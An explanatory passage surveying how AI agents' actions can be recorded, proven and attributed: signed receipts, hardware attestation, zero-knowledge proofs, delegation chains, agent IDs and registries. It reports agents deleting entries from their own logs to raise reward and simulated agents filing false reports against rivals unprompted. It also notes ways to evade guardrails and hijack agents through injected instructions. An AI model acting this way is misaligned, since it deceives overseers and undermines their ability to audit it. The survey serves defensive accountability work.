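
Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a system that decides whether an agent's actions may go ahead and saves each decision to a hash chain before returning it. Shaw ran the system 70 times while causing 13 kinds of fault, such as crashes and full disks. Across 155,946 requests, every decision that reached a client was in the chain. Shaw then changed a database setting so that the database confirmed entries before they were safely on disk. In five runs, crashes erased the records of seven decisions that clients had already received, yet every chain still passed verification.

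Saving the decision first is also the best evidence that the check came before the action. Saving took about 45% of the server's time per decision. On the laptop Shaw used, one customer could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second. However, a recorded permission does not prove that the action happened. In the fault tests, 287 requests received no answer but still left a record, and 4,548 other decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline. A receipt for Ana's deposit could therefore exist even if no money had moved.

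If the deployer runs both the agent and AgentBound, both signatures come from the party under suspicion. In *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the service that receives the agent's request signs instead. Under the paper's protocol, called Sello, the payment company would sign a description of what it received, encrypt it so that only Ana could read it, and publish it in a public log. The agent's access token contains Ana's encryption key, signed by whoever issued the token, so the agent can't substitute another key. A Sello receipt is 467 bytes and takes about 0.45 milliseconds to create and 0.28 to verify. *CATP* (2026) reports 977-byte receipts that take 184 milliseconds to issue and 174 to verify, but these times cover the whole command, which rechecks the audit chain before issuing anything.

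A landlord can trust a payment company's signature more than the deployer's, because the payment company has less reason to lie about Ana's agent. But payment companies gain little by signing. Figuera says no service has adopted Sello.

### Hardware attestation

A signature doesn't show what software produced the signed record. *Attestation* is signed evidence, often from hardware, of which software is running. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use it to prove that an agent's response passed through a particular *guardrail*, a program that screens what an agent does. With a monitor for R1 as the guardrail, the procedure would be as follows:

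1. The deployer loads the monitor, whose code is public, into an *enclave*, a protected area that the rest of the computer cannot inspect or change. The private agent goes in afterwards.
2. The hardware computes a hash of the monitor as it loads. This hash is called the *measurement*.
3. When the agent proposes the deposit, the monitor checks it and computes a hash of the input and the output.
4. The platform signs a document containing both hashes, using a key that the deployer cannot reach.
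5. The landlord computes the measurement from the public code, compares it with the one in the document, and checks the signature and the other hash.

The landlord learns which monitor ran without seeing how Ana's agent works. But he needs the input and the output to check the second hash, and these could include Ana's messages to other landlords. If the monitor hashed only the output, the landlord would know that a check took place but not what the monitor checked.

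Jin and colleagues altered the guardrail's code in 10 tests, the attestation document in 100 and the response in another 100. Verification detected every change. Running inside the enclave made the agent and its guardrail 25% to 38% slower, and each attestation took another 98 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, about 18.5 times as much, mainly because the enclave needs a lot of memory.

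They warn against treating the result as proof of safety. One of their guardrails caught only 54% of unsafe content, and an attestation would be just as valid for the 46% it missed. Because the code has to be public, a dishonest developer can also practise getting around the guardrail.

With attestation, the landlord no longer has to trust the deployer, but he does have to trust the hardware vendor's statements about its keys and the independence of whoever checks the evidence. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) uses the roles in an existing internet architecture for attestation. An *attester*, here the deployer's computer, produces the evidence. A *verifier* compares it with the values that unaltered software should give, and a *relying party*, here the landlord, acts on the result. Sokolov tested binding records of agents' actions to attestations on an emulated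 security chip. The verifier detected a swapped model, an old attestation presented as new, and a forged action record. Because the chip was emulated, the test is evidence that the protocol works, but it doesn't show that real hardware resists attack.

Attackers can extract secrets from the enclaves in some real hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks published in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that do this with a small device placed between a computer's memory modules and their slots. An attacker who obtained a signing key this way could forge attestations. Both attacks need physical access, so a computer in a guarded data centre is safer than one in a private home. This is a problem for people who run their own agents, because they have physical access to the computer they want to prove is trustworthy.

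### Zero-knowledge proofs of compliance

A zero-knowledge proof could hide more of Ana's record and remove the need to trust a chip maker. For R1, the public statement would be that the log with a certain hash contains an ownership check for the same flat before every payment. The log would stay hidden, along with Ana's addresses and budget.

Researchers have mostly measured proofs of simpler statements. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026), a trading agent proved that an order was below a client's limit without revealing the order's value. If a platform capped holding deposits at €1,000, the same method would let Ana prove that hers was under the cap without revealing that it was €600.

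Her agent would first compute a *commitment* to the amount v:

C = vG + rH

G and H are public points on a mathematical curve, and r is a random number that the agent keeps secret. C reveals nothing about v, and the agent can't later pretend that C stood for a different amount. The platform then computes

1000G − C = (1000 − v)G − rH

which is a commitment to the difference between the cap and the deposit. It can do this without knowing v. Finally, the agent proves that v and 1000 − v both lie between zero and a fixed upper bound, such as 2³². If the deposit were €1,200, the difference would be −200. The arithmetic wraps round like the hours on a clock, so −200 would become an enormous number far above the bound, and the agent could not produce a valid proof.

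A range proof of this kind for 32-bit numbers is 608 bytes long, and on one ordinary processor core it took 6.2 milliseconds to create and 1.0 milliseconds to verify. The agent also has to build a one-time number and the payment's reference into the proof, so that it can't reuse the proof for another payment.

Proving compliance with richer rules takes longer. In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) proved that an agent's plan satisfied a policy. The verifier sees an identifier for the agent, a hash of the plan, a one-time number and a time, but not the plan itself, the agent's secret key or any private attributes. The proof was 805 bytes long and took 352 milliseconds to create and 309 to verify, including the time to start the program. This type of proof depends on a setup procedure that outsiders have to trust.

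Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández stress that a valid proof covers the action the agent asked to take, which may differ from what it then does. Ana's agent could prove that a deposit on 12 Mill Lane is allowed and then pay for a flat in Station Road instead. The payment company could prevent this by refusing any payment that does not match the hash in the proof.

A proof about a whole system would cover more than one log. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that proves that a secret system satisfies a public rule written in temporal logic, which can express R1. The method needs an exact description of how the system moves from one state to the next, so it would suit the payment software around Ana's agent much better than the language model inside it. Proving that a language model computed its output correctly is still very slow.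 Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes for a single output from a model with 13 billion parameters, so an agent that has to act within seconds can't use such proofs for norms that need a language model as judge.

A proof can also be valid when the rule itself is mistaken. According to *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026), the proof covers only the formal claim translated from the policy, and does not show that the policy was wise or the translation correct. Under the flawed version of R1, an agent that checked one flat and paid for another could still produce a valid proof.

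### Comparing the three

| | Signed receipt | Hardware attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it proves | The signers vouched for this action, rule version and verdict | This program produced this output, and from this input if the hash covers it | Hidden data satisfies this exact formula |
| What it reveals | The contents of the receipt, to anyone who can read it | The monitor's code and whatever the verifier must compare with the hash | The formula, a commitment or hash, and the time of the request |
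| Who must be trusted | The signers, and whoever guards their keys | The hardware vendor, the verifier, and anyone with physical access | Whoever translated the rule and, for some proofs, whoever ran the setup |
| Cost | 467 bytes; 0.45 ms to create, 0.28 ms to verify (Figuera) | 98 ms per attestation; 25–38% slower; 18.5 times the server cost (Jin and colleagues) | 608 bytes, 6.2 ms and 1.0 ms for a range (Gopalakrishna); 805 bytes, 352 ms and 309 ms for a plan (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández) |

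The researchers used different computers and timed different things, so small differences in the last row mean little. For an ordinary deposit, a receipt signed by the payment company is probably the best option, since the company knows the amount anyway and has to be involved. Attestation makes more sense when the deployer's own monitor is the only possible source of evidence. A zero-knowledge proof is worth the trouble if the rule is simple and the data are sensitive.

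### Missing entries and false inputs

All of this evidence concerns recorded actions, and the record may be incomplete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no amount of signing can fix this if the suspected party keeps the only record.

The proof compares two possible histories. In the first, an agent sends two emails, both with a person's approval. In the second, it also sends a third email without approval and leaves it out of the log. The auditor sees the same log in both cases, so must give the same verdict. "Every email had approval" would be right for the first history but wrong for the second, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Signatures and hash chains don't help, because the third email was never in the log.

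It is easier to prove that an agent broke a rule than that it kept one. If an agent must get approval for every email it sends, one authenticated email with no matching entry in a complete record of approvals is enough to prove a violation. To show that the agent kept the rule, an auditor needs evidence about every email it sent.

The remedy is a second record that the agent's side does not write. In Zhao's constructed example, a firm's signed log shows three external emails and passes every check, but the mail server shows four. Zhao reports that in the *Hearsay* experiments, a hash chain over the harness's own log exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28. For Ana's agent, the payment company's ledger could serve as this second record. It would reveal a deposit missing from the agent's log, but not if the agent had paid it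 through a different company.

Several incomplete logs can sometimes be used to estimate how many actions none of them recorded. Suppose one log contains 90 of an agent's actions, another contains 80, and 72 appear in both. The second log recorded 72 of the first log's 90 actions, or 80%. If it also recorded 80% of all actions, its 80 actions are 80% of a total of 100. The two logs together contain 98, so about two actions are missing from both. The calculation assumes that the logs lose entries independently of each other and of what the action was.

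*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) tested this approach. When the logs shared exact identifiers, the estimated range contained the true number about 95% of the time. This fell to about 19% when the chance of losing an entry depended on the action. The method can therefore help with accidental losses, but it is unreliable when an agent hides its violations, because the missing entries are the ones that recorded them. The paper also notes that agents have deleted entries from their own logs, sometimes without instruction, when doing so raised their reward.

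A complete record can still be false. Suppose a fraudster who does not own 12 Mill Lane sends Ana's agent a forged ownership document. The agent accepts it, logs an ownership check for the flat, and pays the €600 deposit, which Ana loses. The monitor finds a check before the payment and returns "kept". The receipt has two genuine signatures, and an auditor who replays the decision gets the same verdict. An attestation correctly shows that the unaltered monitor ran, and a zero-knowledge proof is valid because the log does contain a check for that flat before the payment.

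The agent would be safer relying on an answer signed by the official land register than on a document from the landlord. Gopalakrishna calls the underlying problem *source integrity*, because a proof concerns the committed value, not the value in the original database. The database could sign the commitment. Alternatively, the software that reads the database could run in an enclave, with the attestation tied to the proof so that neither can be replaced separately. The enclave must open its own encrypted connection to the database, or the computer around it could supply false data. Gopalakrishna tested this design with a mock attestation service, not real hardware. Even a signed answer from the register would be wrong if the fraudster had changed the register itself.

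Receipts would still help Ana after the fraud. If hers included a hash of the forged document, she could show that the agent had been deceived and had not skipped the check. This might decide whether the deployer or the fraudster owes her the money.

### What happens after a breach

Evidence of a violation has little effect unless someone acts on it. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated platforms where agents could report each other and the platform could remove offenders, who then earned nothing more. The three simulations involved agents writing social media posts to market products, chatbot services competing for users, and fishing companies sharing a lake. Each ran for 15 rounds and had written norms, such as a ban on deceptive advertising.

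Half the agents in each simulation were "bad". The researchers made some by training a language model on harmful advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. They made others by instructing the model to win at all costs, sometimes adding hints or direct orders to abuse the reporting system.

At first the platform removed every agent that anyone reported. The specially trained bad agents broke the norms more often than the good ones. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the bad agents also filed false reports to get rid of competitors, though nobody had told them to. The platform removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the bad agents reported mostly real offenders, because an overfishing rival harmed them directly and accurate reports served their interests. But when the researchers told agents to win at all costs, false reports destroyed the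 fishing group within three rounds.

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four other systems:

- *Checked*: a small language model reviews each report, and the platform removes the accused only if the model finds a clear violation.
- *Backfire*: the same, but the platform removes the reporter if the model rejects the report.
- *RepVote*: each agent has a reputation based on its past reports. The platform adds up the reputations of everyone who reports an agent, and reviews the case only when the total is high enough.
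- *EscRepVote*: the same, but each further false report costs more reputation than the last.

In RepVote, an agent with v valid reports and f false ones has a reputation of (2 + v) / (3 + v + f). A newcomer starts at 2/3, just enough for its report to trigger a review. An agent with ten valid and ten false reports still has 0.52, so two reports from such agents would trigger a review. EscRepVote replaces f with k(1 + 2 + … + f), where k sets how harsh the penalty is. With k = 3, the same agent's reputation is 0.07, and triggering a review would take ten reports from such agents.

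The table shows how well each system picked out the specially trained bad agents. Higher scores are better, and a score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random.

| System | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

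Backfire's score of 0.72 reflects mistakes by good agents or the reviewing model. A good agent loses its place if it sends in one inaccurate report, or an accurate one that the model wrongly rejects. Backfire did very well against agents with direct orders to abuse the system, scoring 6.83 in the chatbot simulation, where EscRepVote scored 1.83. But a platform rarely knows in advance what kind of abuse to expect. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and bad agent, partly because a false report reduces the reporter's influence without removing it.

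The scores count removals, so they do not show whether the threat of removal made any agent behave better. Bad agents are probably much rarer on real platforms, so false alarms would be a bigger problem there. Ye and Steinhardt did not test attacks on the reviewing model, such as posts written to fool it. They also left open what happens when agents come and go, which matters because removing an agent for breaking R2 does little good if it can quickly return under a new name.

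## What an agent's identifier identifies

A platform that removes an agent for breaking R2 has to decide exactly what to remove. Ana can start another copy if the platform blocks only the one that sent the fourth request, but blocking the language model behind that copy shuts out every other customer whose agent uses the same model. "The agent" can mean at least six things, and people need to identify them for different reasons.

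| What "the agent" may mean | A possible identifier | When someone needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A hash of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour | To find out whether a safety test covered it |
| The software around the model | A version number for its instructions and tools | To learn what it can do, or to recall a faulty version |
| One running instance | A session number | To find out which copy sent a message |
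| The key it holds | The public key | To confirm that the same key holder is writing again |
| The deployer | A company name | To have a malfunctioning agent shut down |
| The principal | Ana's name, or a pseudonym | To recover a deposit, or to count all requests made for her |

Many organisations do not identify their AI agents individually. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave their agents identities of their own, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, which work like passwords for software. If ten agents share a key and one of them pays a fraudster, investigators can't tell from the key alone which agent made the payment.

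### An identifier plus attributes

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly each chat session. They chose instances because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them. They compared the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a particular Boeing 747 but can also lead to information about other planes of that type.

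An ID in their scheme consists of a unique string, called the identifier, and a set of attributes. They suggest that the identifier combine a part shared by every instance of the system with a part unique to the instance. Ana's agent, for example, might be "flatfinder-4:82c1". Attributes are any other information that might help somebody decide how to deal with the instance, such as past incidents, test results, its instructions and memory, or its relationships to other agents. For a first trial, Chan and colleagues suggest including a description of the system, a database of incidents involving it, and links to any instances that created this one or that it created.

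Different parties should see different attributes. The booking platform would receive the ID when Ana's agent contacts it, and an auditor might get it from the platform later. A landlord could see the incident record, but only a public authority could see Ana's name. The agent's instructions are harder to handle because they might reveal that someone has tampered with the agent but might also contain Ana's salary. The deployer could disclose only whether the instructions contain an attack. The scheme cannot stop recipients from passing on what they learn.

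A landlord can rely on an ID only if it withstands three kinds of attack:

- *Tampering*: an attacker changes the ID on its way to the landlord. The encrypted connections that websites already use prevent this.
- *ID spoofing*: an attacker invents an ID and claims that the deployer issued it. The deployer's digital signature would expose the forgery.
- *Instance spoofing*: an attacker attaches a genuine ID to a different agent.

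Instance spoofing is the hardest to stop. Suppose a fraudster copies the ID of Ana's agent, which has a clean record, and attaches it to his own agent. The deployer's signature on the ID is still valid, because the fraudster hasn't changed the ID. The landlord needs a second signature, made with a key the fraudster doesn't have, that ties the ID to the message he received.

An ID can be wrong even if it passes all these checks. When the paper came out, OpenAI had released several versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people. A service could limit how many requests an agent without an ID may make, but should still give it access.

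*OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) describes how a system might issue such IDs. It is a draft specification for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It extends OAuth, a standard that lets one online service use a person's account at another, as when a calendar reads flight bookings. At present, a company that runs agents registers once with OAuth and runs all of them under one identifier, so websites can't tell them apart. Under the draft, an *attester* gives each instance its own identifier and can also vouch for the model. The attester is typically the company's own control software, so its statements are weaker evidence than an independent party's.

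### Copies, replacements, sub-agents and mergers

Suppose Ana's agent makes a thousand copies of itself. Each copy can behave differently, so Chan and colleagues would give each its own ID with a link to the original. If one copy lies to a landlord, an investigator needs to find that copy, and the other 999 may have done nothing wrong. R2, however, requires an identifier that all the copies share, so that a single counter covers them. This identifier has to stand for Ana, because a counter tied to the model's hash would include other customers' requests too.

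Links to a common ancestor could serve the same purpose, but Ana could break them by pasting the old conversation into a new session. Keys don't solve the problem either. If all the copies hold the same key, their signatures look the same, so a thousand agents can pass for one. A deployer can issue each copy a separate key or lock the key inside a chip. Otsuka and colleagues note that hardware makes cloning harder but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker can set up the same protected software on many machines.

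If a deployer replaces an agent's model but the agent keeps its key, its signatures remain valid. A landlord who has arranged a viewing with the agent still wants to reach the same agent, with the same memory and the same principal. But a safety certificate for the old model is no evidence that the new one is safe.

Chan and colleagues would change the part of the identifier that names the system. In McGuinness's draft, the instance keeps its identifier, but the attester must issue fresh evidence about the model before the instance can obtain more access tokens. Otsuka and colleagues describe a stricter design that puts the model's hash in the agent's identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. This protects better against someone secretly swapping the model, but a routine update would cut the landlord off from the agent that holds his appointment. It seems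 better to keep the instance's identifier and let certificates for the old model lapse. But the deployer would have to report the change, and a token renewed without fresh evidence still carries the old model's details.

The key can also change while everything else stays the same, for instance when the agent moves to another server. McGuinness calls keys "binding material, not identity", and the draft forbids deriving the instance's identifier from its key. This is sensible because replacing keys is good security practice, and if a new key meant a new identity, replacing it would also erase a bad record.

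If Ana's agent starts a sub-agent to deal with landlords in Station Road, the sub-agent needs its own identifier and a link to Ana's agent. Chan and colleagues imagine someone whose agent starts sub-agents at several companies to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's identifier, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. They concede that the police could probably do this by tracing internet addresses, but more slowly. Under McGuinness's draft, the sub-agent's access token also names the agent that started it, so an agent cannot escape its record by working through sub-agents. The draft sets no rules of its own for sub-agents that run on another company's platform.

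Finally, Ana and her friend Ben decide to share a flat, and their agents merge their memories. Chan and colleagues treat the result as a new instance with links to both originals, because the originals may carry on separately. The links are useful for checking norms as well as for tracing complaints. If Ben's agent verified the owner of 12 Mill Lane before the merger, a monitor can confirm that the merged agent's deposit complies with R1 only if it has access to Ben's trace. The drawback is that Ben's history is now linked to Ana too. The merged agent also has two principals, and Otsuka and colleagues list how to divide liability between several principals as an unsolved problem. A document signed by both Ana and Ben, stating how much the agent may spend for each of them, would at least show on whose authority the agent paid.

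### Delegation as a chain of signed grants

An identifier lets the payment company recognise Ana's agent, but it doesn't show that Ana allowed the agent to pay. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, build on the idea of agent IDs to supply this evidence. They use three *tokens*, which are small pieces of signed data:

- The *user ID token* describes Ana. An identity provider such as her bank issues it, as in an ordinary online login.
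- The *agent ID token* identifies the agent and can include attributes such as its limitations.
- The *delegation token* authorises the agent to act for Ana. She signs it herself, and it contains hashes of the other two tokens, the scope of the permission, an expiry date, and an address where services can check whether she has withdrawn it.

Ana logs in to the identity provider, registers her agent there and signs the delegation token. When the agent tries to pay a deposit, the payment company checks that the three tokens belong together and that the permission is still valid and covers the deposit.

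South and colleagues recommend defining the scope mainly by resources, such as accounts and files, because tasks are hard to define precisely. A program can enforce "charge this card at most €1,000" but not "find me a nice flat". A language model could translate Ana's wishes into such rules for her to approve. But if the system asks for approval too often, people start agreeing without reading.

A sub-agent needs a further grant from the agent that started it. In the scheme of Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, the grants form an ordered chain that leads back to a party the verifier trusts, and each grant can only narrow the one before it. An action *a* at time *t* is allowed only if

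a ∈ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ and t ≤ min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

where Sᵢ is the set of actions that the i-th grant permits and Tᵢ is its expiry time. Ana's chain might have two grants:

| Grant | Permitted actions | Spending limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana to her agent | Contact landlords, pay deposits | €1,000 | 30 June |
| Agent to sub-agent | Contact landlords in Station Road | €0 | Tonight |

If the sub-agent tries to pay €600, the payment company refuses, even though Ana's own grant would cover it. If Ana withdraws her grant, the sub-agent's grant fails too. Withdrawal is more complicated when two people use the same sub-agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system called VERA, in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain still authorises it. If Ana withdrew her grant, the sub-agent could keep working for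 Ben.

Delegation chains that cross company boundaries are much harder to check. According to the IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a working draft, often only the issuing company's policy prevents a later grant from exceeding an earlier one, and outsiders can't verify from the grant itself that it stays within those limits. Companies also lack a common vocabulary for permissions, so a program may be unable to determine whether "contact landlords" is narrower than "send messages". Otsuka and colleagues reported in April 2026 that no deployed protocol could prove, three or four steps down a chain, which person had authorised which agent to do what.

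Even a perfect chain proves only that Ana gave permission. If a landlord's message contains hidden instructions that take over her agent, every signature remains valid while the agent works for someone else. The limits in the grant then restrict how much harm it can do. The chain also leads back to Ana's ID token, which may contain the name she wants to keep from the platform. South and colleagues suggest credentials that disclose only the facts a service needs.

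### The ABCD framework and identification by behaviour

A proposal from October 2026 combines several of these identifiers. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, call it the ABCD framework, after its four layers:

- *Algorithmic fingerprint*: the model's hash, architecture and version.
- *Behavioural fingerprint*: measurements of the agent at work, such as its response time and the share of requests it refuses.
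- *Cryptographic identity*: an identifier computed from the agent's public key. The agent proves that the identifier is its own by signing a message that the other party chooses.
- *Delegation*: the agent's owner, its permissions and the period for which they are valid.

The cryptographic layer tells agents apart, since many agents can share a model and therefore its hash. The behavioural layer is meant to detect when someone has secretly replaced an agent's model. Outsiders can't compute the running model's hash because the company keeps the weights private. Hardware attestation could help, but Ramil and colleagues leave it out so that the framework works on ordinary computers.

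Their example is a trading agent whose response time is normally 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The system raises an alert if the measured time differs from the norm by more than three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. A response time of 280 milliseconds triggers an alert, while 230 would not. Ramil and colleagues prove that the framework detects every swap that pushes some measurement past its limit, but this nearly restates the rule. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show whether real swaps have such effects. An attacker who installed a faster model could add a delay to stay within the limit.

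The alarm would also go off for agents that nobody has touched. Ramil and colleagues list eight kinds of behavioural data. If a platform turned each into a number, and these numbers varied independently and followed a normal distribution, chance would push an unchanged agent past at least one limit in about 2.1% of checks. With 100,000 unchanged agents, that is about 2,100 false alarms per round of checks. Ramil and colleagues suggest monitoring more kinds of behaviour to catch more swaps, but this would also produce more false alarms.

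The length of the observation period matters too. Their example uses 30 days, so if Ana's deployer replaced the model last night, only about a thirtieth of the data would come from the new one. A shorter period would show the change sooner but give noisier results.

Otsuka and colleagues reject behaviour as a sign of identity because an agent may act differently each time it receives the same prompt. This goes too far, since thousands of replies taken together could reveal that a different model is producing them. The stronger objection is that behaviour can't distinguish the thousand copies of Ana's agent, because they all share the same patterns of behaviour. New instructions or a slower server could also make an unchanged model look like a different one. A platform could reasonably respond to a change in behaviour by asking the deployer for fresh evidence about the model, but it should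 not treat the change as proof of a new identity.

The delegation layer is more practical because it gives an owner time to stop a suspicious payment. In the trading example, transactions above $10,000 wait for 64 blocks on a blockchain, or about 13 minutes. Withdrawing permission takes about 20 blocks to become final, so the owner has to act within roughly the first nine minutes. A similar delay would give Ana time to stop a large deposit, though a landlord with several applicants might not wait. If the payment goes through, the framework can prove which registered owner is liable, but it can't force that owner to pay back more than the collateral locked in the system. The owner may also be registered under a pseudonym.

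### What the IETF has left unsettled

Standards bodies have not yet agreed on which of these things to identify. At a June meeting, the OAuth working group discussed whether to combine seven overlapping drafts on delegation or whether it was "way too early" (IETF, 2026). Participants also asked whether agents could simply use identities from WIMSE, another IETF group that works on identifying running software. According to IETF notes from a July WIMSE session, an updated design document covered the difference between a piece of software and one running instance of it.

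The question came up again in November at IETF 127 in San Francisco. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that a joint session of the two groups examined the assumptions behind OAuth's identifiers, and observes that the field has often been imprecise about whether they refer to software or to an instance of it. Sub-agents make the question harder, because it is unclear what a service needs to know about the agents and people behind the agent that contacts it.

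The IETF has also been slow to take up accountability as a subject of its own. In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed an exploratory session on agents that act for people across several services and organisations. The IETF declined the request in July, but an AUDIT session took place at the November meeting.

Experts disagree about how much new identity technology agents need. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers at companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, proposes applying existing standards instead of writing new protocols. Otsuka and colleagues think identity systems for agents have to start from first principles. Existing standards are probably enough to identify the running software, and Otsuka and colleagues themselves report that the financial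 technology company Block already uses a combination of them in production. The case for something new is stronger when a chain of agents crosses several companies, because nobody has deployed a way to verify the whole chain.

Flanagan asks why a service wants to identify an agent. It might want to assign liability, block attacks, serve agents more efficiently, or protect a business that depends on people seeing advertisements. These purposes require different information, and some may not require an identity at all. A service can check that an agent has authority to act without learning who granted it. Flanagan worries most that the data exchanged to establish trust could let services connect a person's activities, such as looking for affordable housing, managing an illness, and seeking a new job without telling an employer.

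## How agent registries work

When Ana's agent writes to a landlord, the landlord can check the signature on the message, but he also needs to know whose key made it and whether that key is still valid. He can look this up in a *registry*. A registry enrols agents, binds each one to a cryptographic key, answers queries about them, logs changes, and revokes identifiers when something goes wrong.

Agent registry designs differ in who does these jobs and who can see the results. Some registries already hold thousands of entries, while others exist only as drafts and demonstration software.

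### Following Ana's agent through the five jobs

In *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025) describe how a registry could do most of this. Suppose a company called Flatfinder deploys Ana's agent and wants to register it.

Flatfinder sends a request with the agent's name, version and network address, and a description of what the agent can do. A *registration authority* checks who the applicant is and whether the request follows the registry's rules, either automatically or with a human reviewer. The registry now has a record of which company runs the agent and what the agent is for. If Ana ran the agent herself, the registry would have her name instead, and perhaps a copy of her passport.

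The request also contains the agent's public key and a signature made with the matching secret key. The registration authority passes the request to a *certificate authority*, which signs a certificate linking the agent's name to the public key. The registry never receives the secret key, so its staff can't sign messages with it. But a dishonest employee could issue a second certificate that links the same name to somebody else's key.

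When the agent asks for a viewing at 12 Mill Lane, the landlord's software sends the agent's name to the registry. The registry finds the record, verifies the certificate and returns the agent's address. The query also gives the registry a record that this landlord is dealing with this agent. If the name belongs to Ana's agent alone, a month of queries forms a dated list of the landlords she has approached. That list may well be the most revealing information the registry has about her, and the registry collects it even if Flatfinder never provided her name. The agent could avoid many of these queries by carrying a recent, signed statement from the registry that its certificate is valid.

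Later, Flatfinder moves the agent to a new server and gives it a new key. The registry records the old key, the new one and the time of the change. If a deposit goes missing, an investigator can use this history to find out which key was valid when the agent paid. Flatfinder must also renew the registration before it expires, so the registry's records show roughly how long Ana's search has lasted.

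Finally, suppose a thief copies the agent's key. Flatfinder reports the theft, and the registry revokes the certificate. Huang and colleagues mention two standard ways for the landlord to find out. He can download a list of all revoked certificates, which doesn't reveal which agent he is interested in, but he would accept the thief's messages if his copy predated the revocation. Or he can ask about one certificate at a time, which gives a more current answer but reveals to the registry which agent he is dealing with.

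### The Agent Name Service and DNSid

Huang and colleagues modelled their registry on the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into network addresses. They put the agent's main skill and version into its name, so Ana's agent might have been called "a2a://flatfinder.ViewingRequests.ExampleCorp.v1.0". A search could accept a range of versions, which would let the landlord find the agent again after an update.

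The project has since moved to ordinary domain names. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* gives the example "ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com". A counterparty checks that the agent's identity belongs to the domain, the registration is current, and the agent holds the right key. If Ana's agent used the name "search.flatfinder.example", the landlord would learn which company runs it but not who Ana is.

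The weak point is the registration authority. Suppose a fraudster bribes one of its employees to issue a certificate that links "search.flatfinder.example" to the fraudster's key. Every signature on the false certificate is valid, so the landlord can't distinguish it from a genuine one.

A *transparency log* can expose the fraud. It is a public record to which its operator can add entries but from which nobody can remove them unnoticed. Web browsers already use such logs to catch wrongly issued website certificates. A log usually arranges its entries in a *Merkle tree*, which combines their hashes in pairs until only one hash, the *root*, remains. For a log with four entries, whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, the root is

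R₄ = H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄))

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins data, as in a hash chain. The operator signs the root and publishes it.

Suppose the third entry is the certificate of Ana's agent. To prove that it is in the log, the operator gives the landlord h₄ and H(h₁ ‖ h₂). The landlord computes h₃ from the certificate, combines it with h₄, combines the result with H(h₁ ‖ h₂), and checks that he gets R₄. The proof stays short as the log grows. In a log with a million entries, he would need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash has 32 bytes.

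The tree also reveals tampering with old entries. When the log has grown to eight entries, its root is

R₈ = H(R₄ ‖ S)

where S is the combined hash of entries five to eight. Anyone who kept a copy of R₄ can ask the operator for S and confirm that the new log still contains the old one. If the operator had altered or deleted the third entry, the left half of the tree would no longer produce R₄, and the operator could not find a value of S that made the equation work.

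This helps against the fraudster if landlords reject any certificate without proof that it is in the log. The fraudster must then publish the false certificate where everyone can see it. Flatfinder can run a program that checks each new entry for the company's domain. If the program finds a key that Flatfinder never created, the company can demand a revocation, and the authority can't erase the evidence.

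The log doesn't prevent the fraud, however. The fraudster can use the certificate until somebody notices it, which could take a long time if Flatfinder doesn't watch the log. A dishonest log operator could also show the landlord one version of the log and Flatfinder another. They would discover this only by comparing roots, but two different signed roots for a log of the same length would prove that the operator had cheated. The log also doesn't help against a fraudster who registers "flatfinder-rentals.example" under his own name, because that entry is true.

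Publishing every registration also reduces privacy. If Flatfinder registered a separate name for each customer, anyone could see from the log how many customers it had and when each one started looking for a flat.

The Agent Name Service is now a project of the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software. Developers can download software that runs the registration procedure and the log, as well as libraries in three programming languages. But the specifications are still drafts, so a landlord can't yet assume that a legitimate agent is registered.

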